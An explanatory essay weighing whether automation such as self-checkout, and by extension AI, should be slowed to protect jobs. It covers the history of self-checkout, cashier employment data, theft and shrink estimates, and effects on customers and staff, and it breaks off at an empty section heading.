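# Should automation be slowed to protect jobs? Self-checkout and the pace of AI adoption

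## What does it mean to slow automation for the sake of jobs?

Automation means using a machine or software to do a task that a paid worker did before. It can make goods and services cheaper, but it can also put people out of work. Some people therefore argue that society should slow it down, so that workers have time to find other jobs. Their most familiar example is self-checkout, where shoppers scan and pay for their own goods at a machine. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI), which can do parts of many office jobs.

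In 2003, a supermarket could replace some of its staffed tills with four self-checkout machines and a station from which one employee watched them. The equipment cost upwards of $80,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers*. NCR, a manufacturer, told the newspaper that a shop would earn this back in 12 to 18 months, and analysts expected the machines to save 80 to 120 hours of labour a week, or two to three full-time jobs. These estimates are roughly consistent, since recovering $80,000 in that time takes $1,000 to $1,500 a week, or roughly $13 for each hour saved, and a cashier could earn up to about $17 an hour.

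### How self-checkout works and how it spread

At a typical machine the customer passes each barcode over a scanner, weighs loose fruit and vegetables, puts everything in a bagging area and pays by card or cash. A scale under the bags weighs each item, and the machine stops if the weight differs from the one on record. An attendant sorts out these problems, checks the age of anyone buying alcohol and watches for theft.

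Shops were handing work to their customers long before self-checkout. In the early 1900s Piggly Wiggly, the first self-service grocery chain, let shoppers collect goods from the shelves instead of asking a clerk, and promised lower prices in return (CNN, 2022). Self-checkout began in Florida in the 1980s, when David R. Humble, the president of an electronics firm, built a prototype after standing in a long queue at a grocery shop. Development took three years of trials and $5 million, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Self-service distribution system*, a 1987 patent by Gentzler, Humble and Tilidetzke, describes a counter where the customer scans an item and lays it on a conveyor belt with a scale underneath. If the weight matches the barcode, the belt carries the item through a tunnel, out of the customer's reach, to be bagged. Otherwise the belt runs backwards and returns the item.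 One cashier takes the money for several counters.

Humble's company, CheckRobot, put its first machines into a Kroger supermarket near Atlanta in 1986. According to a 1988 newspaper report cited by CNN, the system cut the cost of cashiers by as much as 66%. But it spread slowly. Schoenburg (1990), reporting for the Associated Press from a trade fair, found the company's lanes in only 11 supermarkets. People at the fair were already having today's argument. A spokesman for the shop workers' union doubted that customers wanted "to do the work for the store", and a CheckRobot executive replied that the machines would relieve a shortage of young workers.

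Supermarkets began installing self-checkout machines widely in the early 2000s to cut costs during a recession. Kroger had them in about 300 of its 2,300 shops in 2003 and in more than 1,600 about two years later, according to Progressive Grocer's *Kroger Finalized Big Self-checkout Program*. Some chains, including Costco and Albertsons, then removed machines but later brought self-checkout back.

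According to FMI, the trade association of American food retailers, self-checkout handled 23% of transactions in 2019 and 29% in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many customers wanted to keep their distance from staff. Fortune (2023) gives FMI's figure for 2021 as 30%, almost double that of 2018. *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026) gives the latest share as about one-third, with about 60% of transactions still going through ordinary cashier lanes after forty years of self-checkout.

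The University of Leicester reports a higher share, 54% of transactions, from a 2026 study of 39 large retailers. According to RetailDetail, that figure covers only shops that have self-checkout, and those transactions bring in 41% of sales. The average self-checkout basket in those shops is therefore worth about three-fifths as much as the average basket at a staffed till. Self-checkout is still spreading worldwide. Manufacturers shipped nearly 220,000 machines in 2025, the second-highest number on record, according to Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs*.

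### What happens to the cashier's work

By the definition at the start, self-checkout is only partly automation. For *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, the sociologist Andrews studied seven supermarkets of one chain in the north-eastern United States, interviewing fifteen managers and the president of the local union. He found that the machine had taken over only part of the cashier's old job, which was weighing the goods, adding up the bill and taking the payment. The customer does the scanning and most of the bagging, unpaid. The employee watches, helps and fixes problems, typically at four machines. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that shops "are basically transferring the labor to the customer".

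Economists' terms for automation were made for machines that do the whole task, but at self-checkout the customer does part of it. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of paid hours, because tasks have been automated. If a supermarket needs 100 fewer cashier hours a week, it has displaced 100 hours of work, whether it dismisses people, shortens their shifts or leaves posts empty when someone quits. Self-checkout therefore displaces cashier hours even though customers, rather than robots, scan the groceries.

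Two other effects increase demand for labour. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows. If the supermarket passes its savings on in lower prices, customers either buy more there, so the shop needs more people to stock the shelves, or spend the difference elsewhere, so another business hires. In 2003 several grocery chains told the Los Angeles Times that they meant to move clerks to the bakery and the deli counter, where staff could win more sales. The second effect is new tasks, which are jobs for people that a technology creates and that can replace lost work. Examples include watching over four self-checkout machines and repairing them. One of Andrews's interviewees estimated that about one machine broke down every day.

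These gains may not make up for the loss. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo show in their model that automation may reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity, and that new tasks always raise that demand. They call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, and people often suspect that self-checkout is an example.

The last term is externality, a cost or benefit that a decision creates for people who have no part in it. When the supermarket weighs up its $80,000, it counts the wages it will save. It has no reason to count the months a former cashier spends looking for work, the benefits taxpayers pay in the meantime, or the trade the café next door loses. It also doesn't count gains to other people, such as the business that hires because shoppers have money left over.

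### Four proposals that people confuse

Someone who says that self-checkout "should be stopped for the sake of the cashiers" could mean at least four different things.

The simplest way to slow automation is a permanent ban. The supermarket cannot install self-checkout machines, and cashiers keep their tasks.

Slowing a technology means letting supermarkets install the machines, but later or a few at a time. The shops that Andrews studied came close to this under a union contract, which required the chain to give notice before introducing new checkout systems and barred it from laying anyone off because of them. The chain could still leave a post empty when a cashier left. One manager described a cashier on twenty hours a week who left and was not replaced, while a colleague kept all thirty-five of his hours. Hours fell as people quit, and nobody lost a job to the machines. Another manager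 in the study said that her hours had not fallen at all. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework for policy on AI and work, calls measures that buy time in this way "brakes".

Steering changes the kind of machine that businesses adopt. A supermarket might buy handheld computers that help clerks find stock and answer customers' questions, instead of machines that replace cashiers. Acemoglu (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argues for this approach to AI. Steering doesn't have to slow anything down, and its supporters may want the helpful machines to spread as fast as possible.

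Under compensation, the supermarket automates as it pleases, and the people who lose out receive money, training, or help finding other work. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* includes replacement income for those who lose their jobs among the things government can provide. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* makes the related recommendation to monitor AI's effects closely and strengthen society's ability to adapt to them.

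A slowdown changes the pace of adoption, which is how quickly a technology spreads through the economy. A ban also changes the end point, which is how much work the technology eventually takes over. A supermarket that installs four self-checkout machines this year and one that adds a machine a year for four years both end up with four.

In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2026) models automation that varies only in speed. He fixes the share of tasks that machines will eventually do and lets adoption follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If adoption runs twice as fast, the total number of displaced workers stays the same, but twice as many lose their jobs per year at the peak. He mainly compares a path on which adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level with one on which it takes 4.4 years.

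Some policies are hard to classify as either slowing automation or banning it. In 2020 a union federation in Oregon backed a ballot measure to limit shops to running two self-checkout machines each. A temporary cap like that slows adoption, but a permanent one works as a partial ban because it limits how many machines shops can ever run.

### The case for slowing

The argument for slowing automation has five premises, and it needs all of them.

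1. *Displacement causes real harm.* Workers who lose a job lose income, sometimes for years, and some never return to work. If most of them soon found something as good, there would be little to protect them from.

2. *The harm depends on speed.* Training courses have a limited number of places, and the employers who take on displaced workers can absorb only so many at once. In Levy Yeyati's model, going from the 14.6-year path to the 4.4-year path raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%. Without this premise, slowing down would only put the same harm off.

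3. *Firms ignore part of the harm.* In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs spend less, and this lowers the revenue of every firm, including those that dismissed nobody. Levy Yeyati points to a different externality, that each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue for retraining for all the others. Competition adds to the pressure. A former retail executive described self-checkout to CNN as "an arms race" that no shop could afford to sit out. If firms did bear the whole cost, they would have reason to slow down unprompted.

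4. *Slowing costs less than it saves.* Delay means that the gains from automation arrive later, so the harm avoided has to be worth more than the gains postponed. Under Levy Yeyati's main assumptions the fast path is worse for welfare unless full adoption raises the productivity of labour by at least 7.2%.

5. *No cheaper remedy exists.* Paying or retraining the losers would have to cost more than delay, or fail to reach them, or not make up for what they lost.

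### The case against slowing

Opponents answer each of these five premises with an opposing one. They need to be right about only one, because the argument for slowing automation fails if any of its premises is false.

1. *Lost work mostly comes back.* Lower costs and new tasks create jobs to replace the old ones. *The AI Layoff Trap* itself accepts that displacement has largely corrected itself in the past, though it adds that new work has not always kept up over the last four decades. Among the camps into which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts opinion on AI, the "excited" expect it to create large numbers of jobs, many of them in work that depends on human contact.

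2. *Adoption is slow enough already.* Frustrated customers, theft and breakdowns held self-checkout back for decades with little help from the law. The Carnegie Endowment's "patient" camp expects something similar of AI in business, because the systems make mistakes and organisations take time to change how they work.

3. *Firms ignore part of the benefit too.* Customers and other businesses share in the gains from a new machine, and the firm that buys it does not count those either. Its private calculation may therefore lead it to automate too slowly as easily as too fast.

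4. *Slowing costs more than it saves.* Levy Yeyati's threshold cuts both ways, and if AI raises productivity by well over 7.2%, the fast path wins even after counting the workers who never return. Opponents add that the benefits are hard to see in advance. *The Self-Checkout Revolution* recalls that politicians and consumer activists campaigned against barcode scanning at supermarket tills in 1974, at a time when shoppers were complaining of cashiers who charged $1.69 for a 69-cent box of cereal.

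5. *A cheaper remedy exists.* If the trouble is a shortage of training places, governments can pay for more of them and leave the machines alone. In Levy Yeyati's model the gain needed to justify the fast path falls to 3.4% when capacity for retraining is at its most generous. Income support, for its part, can follow the worker into whatever comes next, whereas a rule that delays the machine helps only those who still have the old job.

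## Has self-checkout reduced the number of cashiers?

The United States had about 3.1 million cashiers in 2025, half a million fewer than in 2019. Self-checkout probably explains part of that fall. But the number of cashiers rose over the twenty years before 2019, while supermarkets were installing the machines. Researchers have not yet separated the effect of self-checkout from the effects of other changes in retail.

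### The number of cashiers since 1999

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of cashiers from a survey of employers. Its *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put the number at 3.16 million. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* put it at 3.46 million, and the May 2008 edition put it at 3.55 million. After a deep recession, the number fell to 3.31 million in the May 2011 edition, but the bureau's estimate for May 2019 was 3.60 million. The trend was similar in supermarkets. Grocery stores employed 824,000 cashiers in 2003, and food shops, a slightly wider category, employed 865,000 in 2019.

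In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.33 million cashiers. This time the number did not recover, and the bureau's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* lists 3.1 million.

The loss since 2019 is very uneven. The table's 2025 figures for each type of shop are approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them as whole percentages of the total.

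| Employer | Cashiers, 2019 | Cashiers, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drink shops | 940,000 | 930,000 | −1% |
| General merchandise shops | 765,000 | 500,000 | −35% |
| Petrol stations | 616,000 | 590,000 | −4% |
| All employers | 3,597,000 | 3,106,000 | −14% |

Food shops, where self-checkout began, have lost hardly any cashiers. More than half of the national loss came from general merchandise shops, which include department stores, discount chains and warehouse clubs. Cashiers fell from 24% of these shops' staff in 2019 to 18% in 2022, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 587,000 of them. Those figures imply that the shops lost nearly 180,000 cashiers while their total workforce grew slightly, from about 3.1 million to 3.2 million, so shop closures cannot be the main reason for the loss. Either machines took over the work, or the shops moved people from the tills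 to other tasks.

In its newest projection, dated August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers to fall from 3,106,300 in 2025 to 2,905,700 in 2035, a loss of 200,600 jobs, or 6.5%. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5% over the same decade. Cashiers lose more jobs than any other occupation in the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The Bureau expects retail sales to rise, but says cashiers will not benefit because of the growth of online sales and technology such as self-service checkouts. It does not estimate how much of the decline each will cause.

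The Bureau gave the same two reasons ten years ago. In its forecast for 2016 to 2026, which CareerPlanner reproduces in *Job Outlook for: Cashiers*, it expected the number of cashiers to fall by 29,500, or about 1%. By 2025 the number had fallen by 449,000, or 13%. The Bureau was right about the direction but greatly underestimated the decline, which is a reason to treat its new figure as a rough guide.

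Britain has also lost shop jobs, though the available figures cover all retail workers, not just cashiers. *UK retail employment at lowest on record* (Dabo, 2026) reports an average of 2.81 million retail jobs in 2025, 383,000 fewer than in 2015. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the British government's statistics agency, has tentatively mentioned self-checkout as a cause. It calculated that the share of jobs in England at high risk of automation fell from 8.1% in 2011 to 7.4% in 2017 (ONS, 2019). It said the exact reasons were unclear, but suggested that firms might already have automated some of the jobs, and gave supermarket tills as an example.

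### Why a falling count does not settle the matter

Online shopping reduces the number of people who come to a till. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025) compared American states in 2018 and 2019 and found that where people bought more books and shoes online, local book and shoe shops employed fewer people. The correlations were modest, at −0.34 for books and −0.32 for shoes, and a lack of local shops could be the cause of online buying rather than its result.

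Online orders also change what shop workers do. The Bureau's description of a cashier's duties now includes overseeing self-checkout, stocking shelves and fetching online orders for customers to collect. A cashier who moves to fetching orders full-time is no longer counted as a cashier but still has a job. Outsourcing can similarly lower the total for retail jobs. In Retail Gazette's *Data: Retail industry slashes 225,000 jobs*, Helen Dickinson, head of the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, partly blamed automation for the fall in British retail jobs. She also pointed to warehouse and delivery work that retailers had handed to other companies, some of which the official retail figures leave out.

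The effect of wages on cashier jobs is harder to separate from the effect of the machines. Briefly's *Retailers in UK plan to cut staff hours and jobs* reports that British retailers told the Consortium they planned to use more technology to reduce their need for labour, after a higher minimum wage and higher payroll taxes added £5 billion to employment costs in 2025. If a shop buys self-checkout machines because wages have risen and then employs two fewer cashiers, both the wage rise and the machines caused the job losses.

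A count of people can also miss a cut in hours. A shop that cuts ten cashiers from 30 hours a week to 24 still has ten cashiers, but it has removed as much work as two of those jobs. There are signs that this has happened in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, based on a household survey, shows that the number of full-time cashiers fell by 28%, from 1,398,000 in 2019 to 1,005,000 in 2025. That is twice the fall in the number of all cashiers, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from surveys with different methods. Some cashiers may also have chosen shorter hours. But the pandemic cannot explain the whole fall, because full-time numbers had partly recovered by 2022 and then fell by another 19% in three years. There was no such trend before the pandemic, as the figure for 2000 was 1,352,000, slightly below that for 2019.

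All of these comparisons are between one year and another. The right comparison is between the hours of work that shops pay for with self-checkout and the hours the same shops would have paid for without it. Suppose a growing supermarket installs machines instead of hiring five more cashiers. The machines have displaced five jobs, even though the number of cashiers stays the same. Another supermarket might cut five cashier jobs after installing machines, but would have cut them anyway because of online competition.

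Nobody can observe the same shop with and without self-checkout at the same time, so researchers compare shops that have the machines with similar shops that do not have them yet. Ideally, a chain would install the machines in its shops at different times, chosen for reasons unrelated to staffing, and would share payroll records for every task. Researchers would also follow individual workers, including those who left.

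*Digital Adoption, Labor Demand, and Worker Earnings* (Plotkin, 2026) studies restaurants that joined a delivery app, using administrative records that link workers to their employers. The restaurants cut an hour of their own staff's work for every hour of delivery-platform work they took on. Their staff lost only modest amounts of income because displaced workers found new jobs. Workers at competing restaurants that had not joined lost more, and those restaurants were more likely to close. If self-checkout has the same effect on rival shops, a study that compares shops with and without machines will miss part of the damage. No study of self-checkout appears to follow cashiers in this way.

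### What studies of self-checkout have found

The closest study is *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which uses daily records from 20 shops in a South Korean office-supplies chain from January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the shops installed self-checkout during that time, in January 2022, October 2022 and February 2023. The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a shop after it installs the machines and subtracts the change over the same period in shops without them. This cancels out anything that affected all the shops equally, such as a wave of Covid-19.

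Transactions at staffed tills fell by about 16%, and the average basket there grew by 7%. The number of cashiers fell by about 4%, and each remaining cashier handled about 10% fewer transactions. This is most likely because customers with a few items used the machines and left the larger purchases to the cashiers. Cashiers' productivity therefore fell partly because the measure counts a full trolley and a single item as one transaction each. The measure also excludes sales at the machines, so it does not measure the productivity of the shop as a whole.

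A typical shop in the study had 2.6 cashiers working on a given day, so a fall of 4% means about one cashier fewer on one day in nine. That is far below the two to three full-time jobs that analysts in 2003 expected an American supermarket to save. The Korean shops are much smaller, but they still kept nearly all of their cashiers after moving roughly one transaction in six away from the tills.

Even the 4% is uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis after matching the three shops with similar shops that had no machines. The effect on the number of cashiers disappeared when they used only the closest match for each shop, but was around 3% when they used two to four. Although the data include 13,005 daily records, the machines arrived in only three shops, so a new manager in one of them could change the result by as much as the effect itself. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting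 a statistically significant fall in the number of cashiers but describing staffing as stable in its introduction and conclusion. It counts the people who served at a till each day, not their hours, so it cannot distinguish a cashier who lost a shift from one who spent the day filling shelves.

Besides interviewing supermarket managers, Andrews looked at American employment data up to 2012. Supermarket employment fell between 2000 and 2004 and again between 2008 and 2010. He attributed both falls to recessions because employment rose again afterwards, and argued that the decline should have continued if the machines were replacing workers. This is weak evidence about cashiers because his figures cover all supermarket workers, so they would not change if a chain moved cashiers to the deli counter.

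His interviews help explain why the effect might have been small. Managers could not find enough staff, and one of them, Rick, told him, "I would literally hire twenty cashiers tomorrow if I could." The chain also limited its use of self-checkout, and another manager said it wanted no more than about 17% of its business to go through the machines. American supermarkets now put about a third of their transactions through self-checkout, so the findings may not hold today. Managers also have an interest in saying that nobody lost out, but the president of the local union, who had no such interest, also doubted that technology was behind the chain's shift towards part-time work. He blamed competition from Walmart and the cost of health insurance.

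More recent interviews give similar accounts. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of American cashiers, quotes a manager at a chain of health-food shops who said self-checkout had not cut anyone's hours in his shop. He had also heard of a walkout at another branch, where cashiers feared it would cut theirs. Many interviewees were less worried about their jobs because their shops were short of staff before self-checkout.

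The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024) reports that understaffing is worse where there are self-checkout machines. This may be because shops cut too many staff after installing them, or because shops that cannot find staff are more likely to install them.

*Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out?* (Sheil, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared self-checkout with cashier employment across American states. More self-checkout was associated with fewer cashiers, but the association was not statistically significant. Each state has thousands of shops and many other influences on employment, so state-level data could easily miss a moderate effect, and the result is weak evidence either way.

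### Jobs lost and jobs never filled

A shop can reduce its number of cashiers without dismissing any, because so many leave voluntarily. The Bureau expects about 521,300 openings for cashiers a year up to 2035, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. It expects the occupation to shrink by about 20,000 jobs a year over the same period. Employers as a group could therefore make the whole reduction by leaving about one opening in 26 unfilled. The chain that Andrews studied relied on voluntary departures under its union contract, but a shop without such a contract could easily do the same.

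British job advertisements may show that self-checkout has reduced the hiring of cashiers. Checkout work made up 58% of supermarket vacancies in October 2016 and under 15% in October 2023, according to figures from the job search engine Adzuna reported in Asian Trader's *self checkouts leading to fall in supermarket vacancies*. Checkout vacancies fell by 26% in the last year of that period. Over about five years, the number of self-checkout machines in supermarkets had risen from 53,000 to around 80,000. But some of the fall may reflect a change in how shops describe jobs. A clothing-shop employee told the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, that staff used to belong to a department and that "now you're just a team member". If supermarkets advertise for team members who spend part of the week at a till, those jobs may not be counted as checkout vacancies.

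When a shop leaves a job unfilled, somebody misses out on work. That person will often be looking for a first job, since people aged 16 to 24 held about a third of the jobs in American grocery stores in 2006. Neither layoff records nor interviews with a shop's staff include the people who were never hired.

The direct evidence supports a reduction of only a few per cent of a shop's cashiers, and that estimate rests on three shops in South Korea. A 4% reduction across all American cashiers since 2019 would be about 150,000 jobs, less than a third of the actual fall. The true figure could be much higher, because American shops now rely more heavily on the machines than the shops in these studies did. A large effect is most likely in general merchandise shops, but their figures are equally consistent with shops moving large numbers of cashiers to online orders. There is better reason to think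 that shops left most of the jobs unfilled than that they dismissed cashiers, though no study has counted either group.

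## Who gains and who pays when a shop replaces cashiers with machines?

A machine that replaces cashiers can lead to jobs elsewhere, but only if it saves enough money. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that saves too little to do this.

Suppose a machine replaces 160 hours of work a week by people who earn $20 an hour. If the machine costs $5 for each hour it replaces, the business saves $2,400 a week. If it passes the savings on in lower prices and customers spend the money on other people's work, that money pays for up to 120 hours at the same wage. If the machine costs $19 an hour, the business still gains by buying it and the same 160 hours of work disappear, but the savings are only $160, enough for up to eight hours. The productivity effect of the expensive machine is therefore one-fifteenth as large. This calculation leaves out new tasks, such as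 building and repairing the machines, which would make up some of the loss.

In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu's example of so-so automation is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California car factory. The attempt caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. Acemoglu thinks self-checkout is also so-so, and in MIT News' *Automation drives income inequality* he calls it "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device".

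An MIT task force on the future of work took a slightly more favourable view. In a report quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self checkout*, it reasoned that the machines probably raise productivity somewhat, since shops would otherwise keep their cashiers. But shops buy the machines to raise profit, and profit doesn't account for the unpaid work customers do when they scan their own shopping. Self-checkout could therefore be profitable even if it took more labour in total than a cashier did.

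### An illustrative shop

In a hypothetical shop, self-checkout machines handle 10,000 baskets a week at $20 each, or $200,000 of sales. They save 160 paid hours at $20 an hour, or $3,200. But they also increase shrink, the stock a shop loses to theft, error or damage. If the extra shrink is 1% of those sales, it costs $2,000, leaving the shop with a saving of $1,200 a week before it pays for the machines.

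At the 2003 price of $80,000 for four machines and an attendant's station, the shop would recover its money in 67 weeks, or in 25 weeks without the extra shrink. If the machines saved only 100 hours a week, which is within the range of 80 to 120 that analysts expected in 2003, the extra shrink would cancel the whole saving.

If each customer takes one minute longer than a cashier would have, customers together do about 167 hours of unpaid work a week. That is slightly more than the 160 hours the cashiers lost, so the machines would not have reduced the total work.

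The cashiers lose $3,200 a week in wages. The shop gains $1,200 of this, part of which goes to the manufacturer of the machines. The other $2,000 is the value of goods that customers take without paying for, which is a cost to the shop but a gain to those customers. The extra time customers spend checking out is a loss to them that benefits nobody.

With these numbers, self-checkout fits the description of so-so automation well. The shop can cut its prices by at most $1,200 in total, enough to pay for 60 hours of work elsewhere. Customers who leave with unpaid goods also have $2,000 more to spend, but that isn't a gain in productivity. The machines would look considerably better if there were less shrink or if customers checked out faster.

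### How much shops lose

In June 2026, Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, published the largest study of these losses. ECR Retail Loss, an industry research group, commissioned it. Shops' losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after they introduced self-checkout, according to the University of Leicester. Losses were also 33% higher in shops with the machines than in shops without them, according to The Grocer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the machines, because shoplifting may have been rising anyway during that first year, and the shops that choose self-checkout may be busier or in areas with more theft. But losses also tended to rise with the share of transactions that went through the machines, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026). That pattern makes it more likely that the machines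 are at least partly responsible.

These are increases in shrink, so their cost depends on how much stock the shop was losing before. ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) suggests that a grocer's unexplained losses might be about 1.5% of sales. A 33% increase would then cost about 0.5% of sales. Since the machines handle 41% of sales in the shops Hopkins studied, this extra loss equals about 1.2% of self-checkout sales.

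An earlier study, ECR's *Self-checkout in Retail* (2018), reached a similar figure. According to the summary in ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout*, data on €72 billion of transactions showed that items customers failed to scan came to 0.44% of self-checkout sales. With other kinds of loss included, the group put the total at 1% or more. NCR partly funded the study and, as a maker of the machines, had no interest in exaggerating the losses.

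American campaigners often use a far higher number. UFCW (2026), the largest union of American grocery workers, says theft is 16 times more likely at self-checkout than at staffed tills, but gives no source. R Street Institute's *The Real Reason for Self-Checkout Bans* notes that the sponsor of a Californian bill to restrict the machines has cited a study with the same figure. Even Reason (2026), a magazine that criticises such bills, repeats it.

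The number comes from a press release by Grabango, a company whose product was a rival system without tills. Grabango used cameras to compare what shoppers picked up with what they paid for in nearly 5,000 transactions. Unpaid goods came to 3.5% of sales at self-checkout and 0.21% at staffed tills, a ratio of more than 16. This ratio compares the value lost, including through honest mistakes, so it does not show that theft is 16 times more likely. Grabango also found some loss in 6.7% of self-checkout transactions and 0.32% of those with a cashier, a ratio of 21. The figure for cashiers must rest on very few cases, about eight if half of the transactions were at staffed tills.

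The table applies these estimates to the imaginary shop.

| Estimate | Extra shrink, share of self-checkout sales | Weekly cost | Left from $3,200 | Weeks to recover $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECR, unscanned items only | 0.44% | $880 | $2,320 | 34 |
| ECR, all losses (minimum) | 1.0% | $2,000 | $1,200 | 67 |
| Hopkins, converted as above | 1.2% | $2,400 | $800 | 100 |
| Grabango | 3.3% | $6,600 | −$3,400 | Never |

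Excluding the cost of the machines, the shop breaks even when extra shrink reaches 1.6%. If Grabango's figure were typical, shops would be losing twice what they save in wages, and it is hard to believe they would still be buying machines in near-record numbers.

Hopkins's figures for separate kinds of loss show how much shops can differ. Customers fail to scan something in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50. Choosing the wrong item from the on-screen menu costs much less. A "walkaway", in which a customer leaves without paying, is rarer but costs €88 on average. ECR Retail Loss' *Managing walkaways at the self checkout* (2025), which draws on 18 retailers, puts walkaways at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. In the imaginary shop, these losses total about $900 to $2,800 a week, at $1.16 to the euro. At the top of that range, $400 is left to pay for the machines.

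Nobody knows how much of the loss is theft. The retailers in Hopkins's study gave estimates from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told Convenience Store that most of it came from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes", but the estimates vary too widely for him to be sure. Some remedies work on both theft and mistakes, so the distinction matters less to the shop. When the screen prompts customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% correct the problem, and a thief who thinks they have been detected may well do the same. One retailer cut walkaways by 28% with exit gates.

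Shops may also be getting better at controlling stock losses. Convenience Store reports that shops' total losses are no higher than in 2018, while The Grocer reports that losses at self-checkout have grown as a share of all sales. Both can be true if shops have reduced their other losses.

### Whether customers gain

The extra minute in the example leaves out the time customers spend queuing. In 1987 a Kroger vice-president said self-checkout took shoppers longer but they thought it was faster because they were doing the scanning, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). But a customer who scans for a minute longer and queues for two minutes less saves a minute. If all 10,000 customers did so, they would gain 167 hours a week instead of losing them. Whether that happens depends largely on how many staffed tills the shop closes when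 it installs the machines.

Many customers prefer self-checkout. The Hoot Leeds' *New survey reveals that one in three shoppers admits to stealing* reports that 54.2% of shoppers in a British survey preferred it and 29.8% preferred staffed tills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a figure of 73% for American shoppers in its case for the machines, *Self checkout solutions offer convenience and efficiency*. These answers probably reflect the shops people use now. Someone whose supermarket has eight machines and one open till with a long queue may prefer the machines, but might have liked the shop better before it installed them.

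Yanliu Huang and Farhana Nusrat, researchers at Drexel University, found that customers were more loyal to a shop when they used a staffed till, particularly if they bought more than 15 items. *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes their five studies. In one, they asked people about their latest shopping trip. In three others, participants imagined a trip in which either a cashier scanned and bagged their shopping or they did it themselves. People were less loyal after self-checkout because it took more effort and they felt entitled to service.

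In their last study, Huang and Nusrat recruited people who were about to go shopping. Some read a passage about how rewarding it can be to complete a task that takes effort, and the others read a passage about trees. Among those who read about effort, self-checkout users were as loyal as those who went to a cashier.

It is not clear how much business a shop would lose as a result. The studies measured what people said about their loyalty, and no shop assigned real customers to one kind of till and counted how often they came back. People who already like a shop's staff may also be more likely to choose a cashier. But even a small loss of sales would matter. If the imaginary shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, a 2.4% fall in sales would wipe out its remaining $1,200. Santiago Gallino, the Wharton professor, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is self checkout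 a failed experiment* that customers will leave if a shop has too few staff and forces them to use the machines, especially if they see no link to lower prices.

There is little evidence on whether shoppers get lower prices. Grocers in California argue that restricting self-checkout would raise prices, according to KQED's *California Grocery Prices Could Rise if This Self-Checkout Bill Passes, Grocers Argue*. That would follow if shops now pass on their savings, but it is an interested party's argument, not a measurement. Any effect would also be hard to detect. If the imaginary shop passed on its entire $1,200, a $20 basket would cost 12 cents less, a difference that ordinary changes in food prices would easily hide.

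### The staff who stay

The work changes for cashiers who keep their jobs. The 22 current and former cashiers in *Pseudo-Automation* described dealing with several customers at once, usually because something had gone wrong, and watching for theft. One attendant was helping a customer who had rung up the wrong kind of lemons when she noticed two unpaid items in the bag. She asked whether the customer wanted to pay for them, and the customer swore at her. Attendants often blame the machine to avoid such confrontations. One manager's staff would run after people who had left without paying and tell them their card hadn't gone through.

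Working at a staffed till also became harder, because customers with a few items moved to the machines and those with full trolleys stayed. This is consistent with the larger baskets at staffed tills in the South Korean shops.

But some of the cashiers were better off. One petrol station cashier said the machines gave her more time to make drinks and fill shelves. Others enjoyed the quiet spells or found the work more varied. Nearly all the interviewees were still working as cashiers, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had left because of the machines.

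Surveys suggest that many shops leave too few people in charge of the machines. In 2022, ECR Retail Loss surveyed more than 6,000 self-checkout supervisors at nine large retailers in the United States, Australia and Europe. Of these, 59% usually worked alone, and 38% looked after seven or more machines. Nearly two-thirds said they could not cope, or could cope only when the shop was quiet. About a third saw violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, and those with more machines reported it more often.

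*Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) uses the Shift Project's survey of US workers at large shops and restaurants. In workplaces with self-checkout, 29% of workers said there were always too few staff to get the work done, compared with 23% elsewhere. Workers in always understaffed workplaces were more than twice as likely to say that customers often or always bullied them (25% against 11%).

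The link between self-checkout itself and bullying was much weaker. Workers with the machines were 12% more likely to report frequent bullying, so if 15 in 100 workers reported it in shops without self-checkout, about 17 in 100 would report it in shops with it. The survey did not follow shops over time, so it can't show whether conditions got worse after shops installed the machines. If understaffing is the main problem, a shop could solve much of it by keeping the machines and adding attendants, though it would save less in wages.

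### Shops that removed the machines

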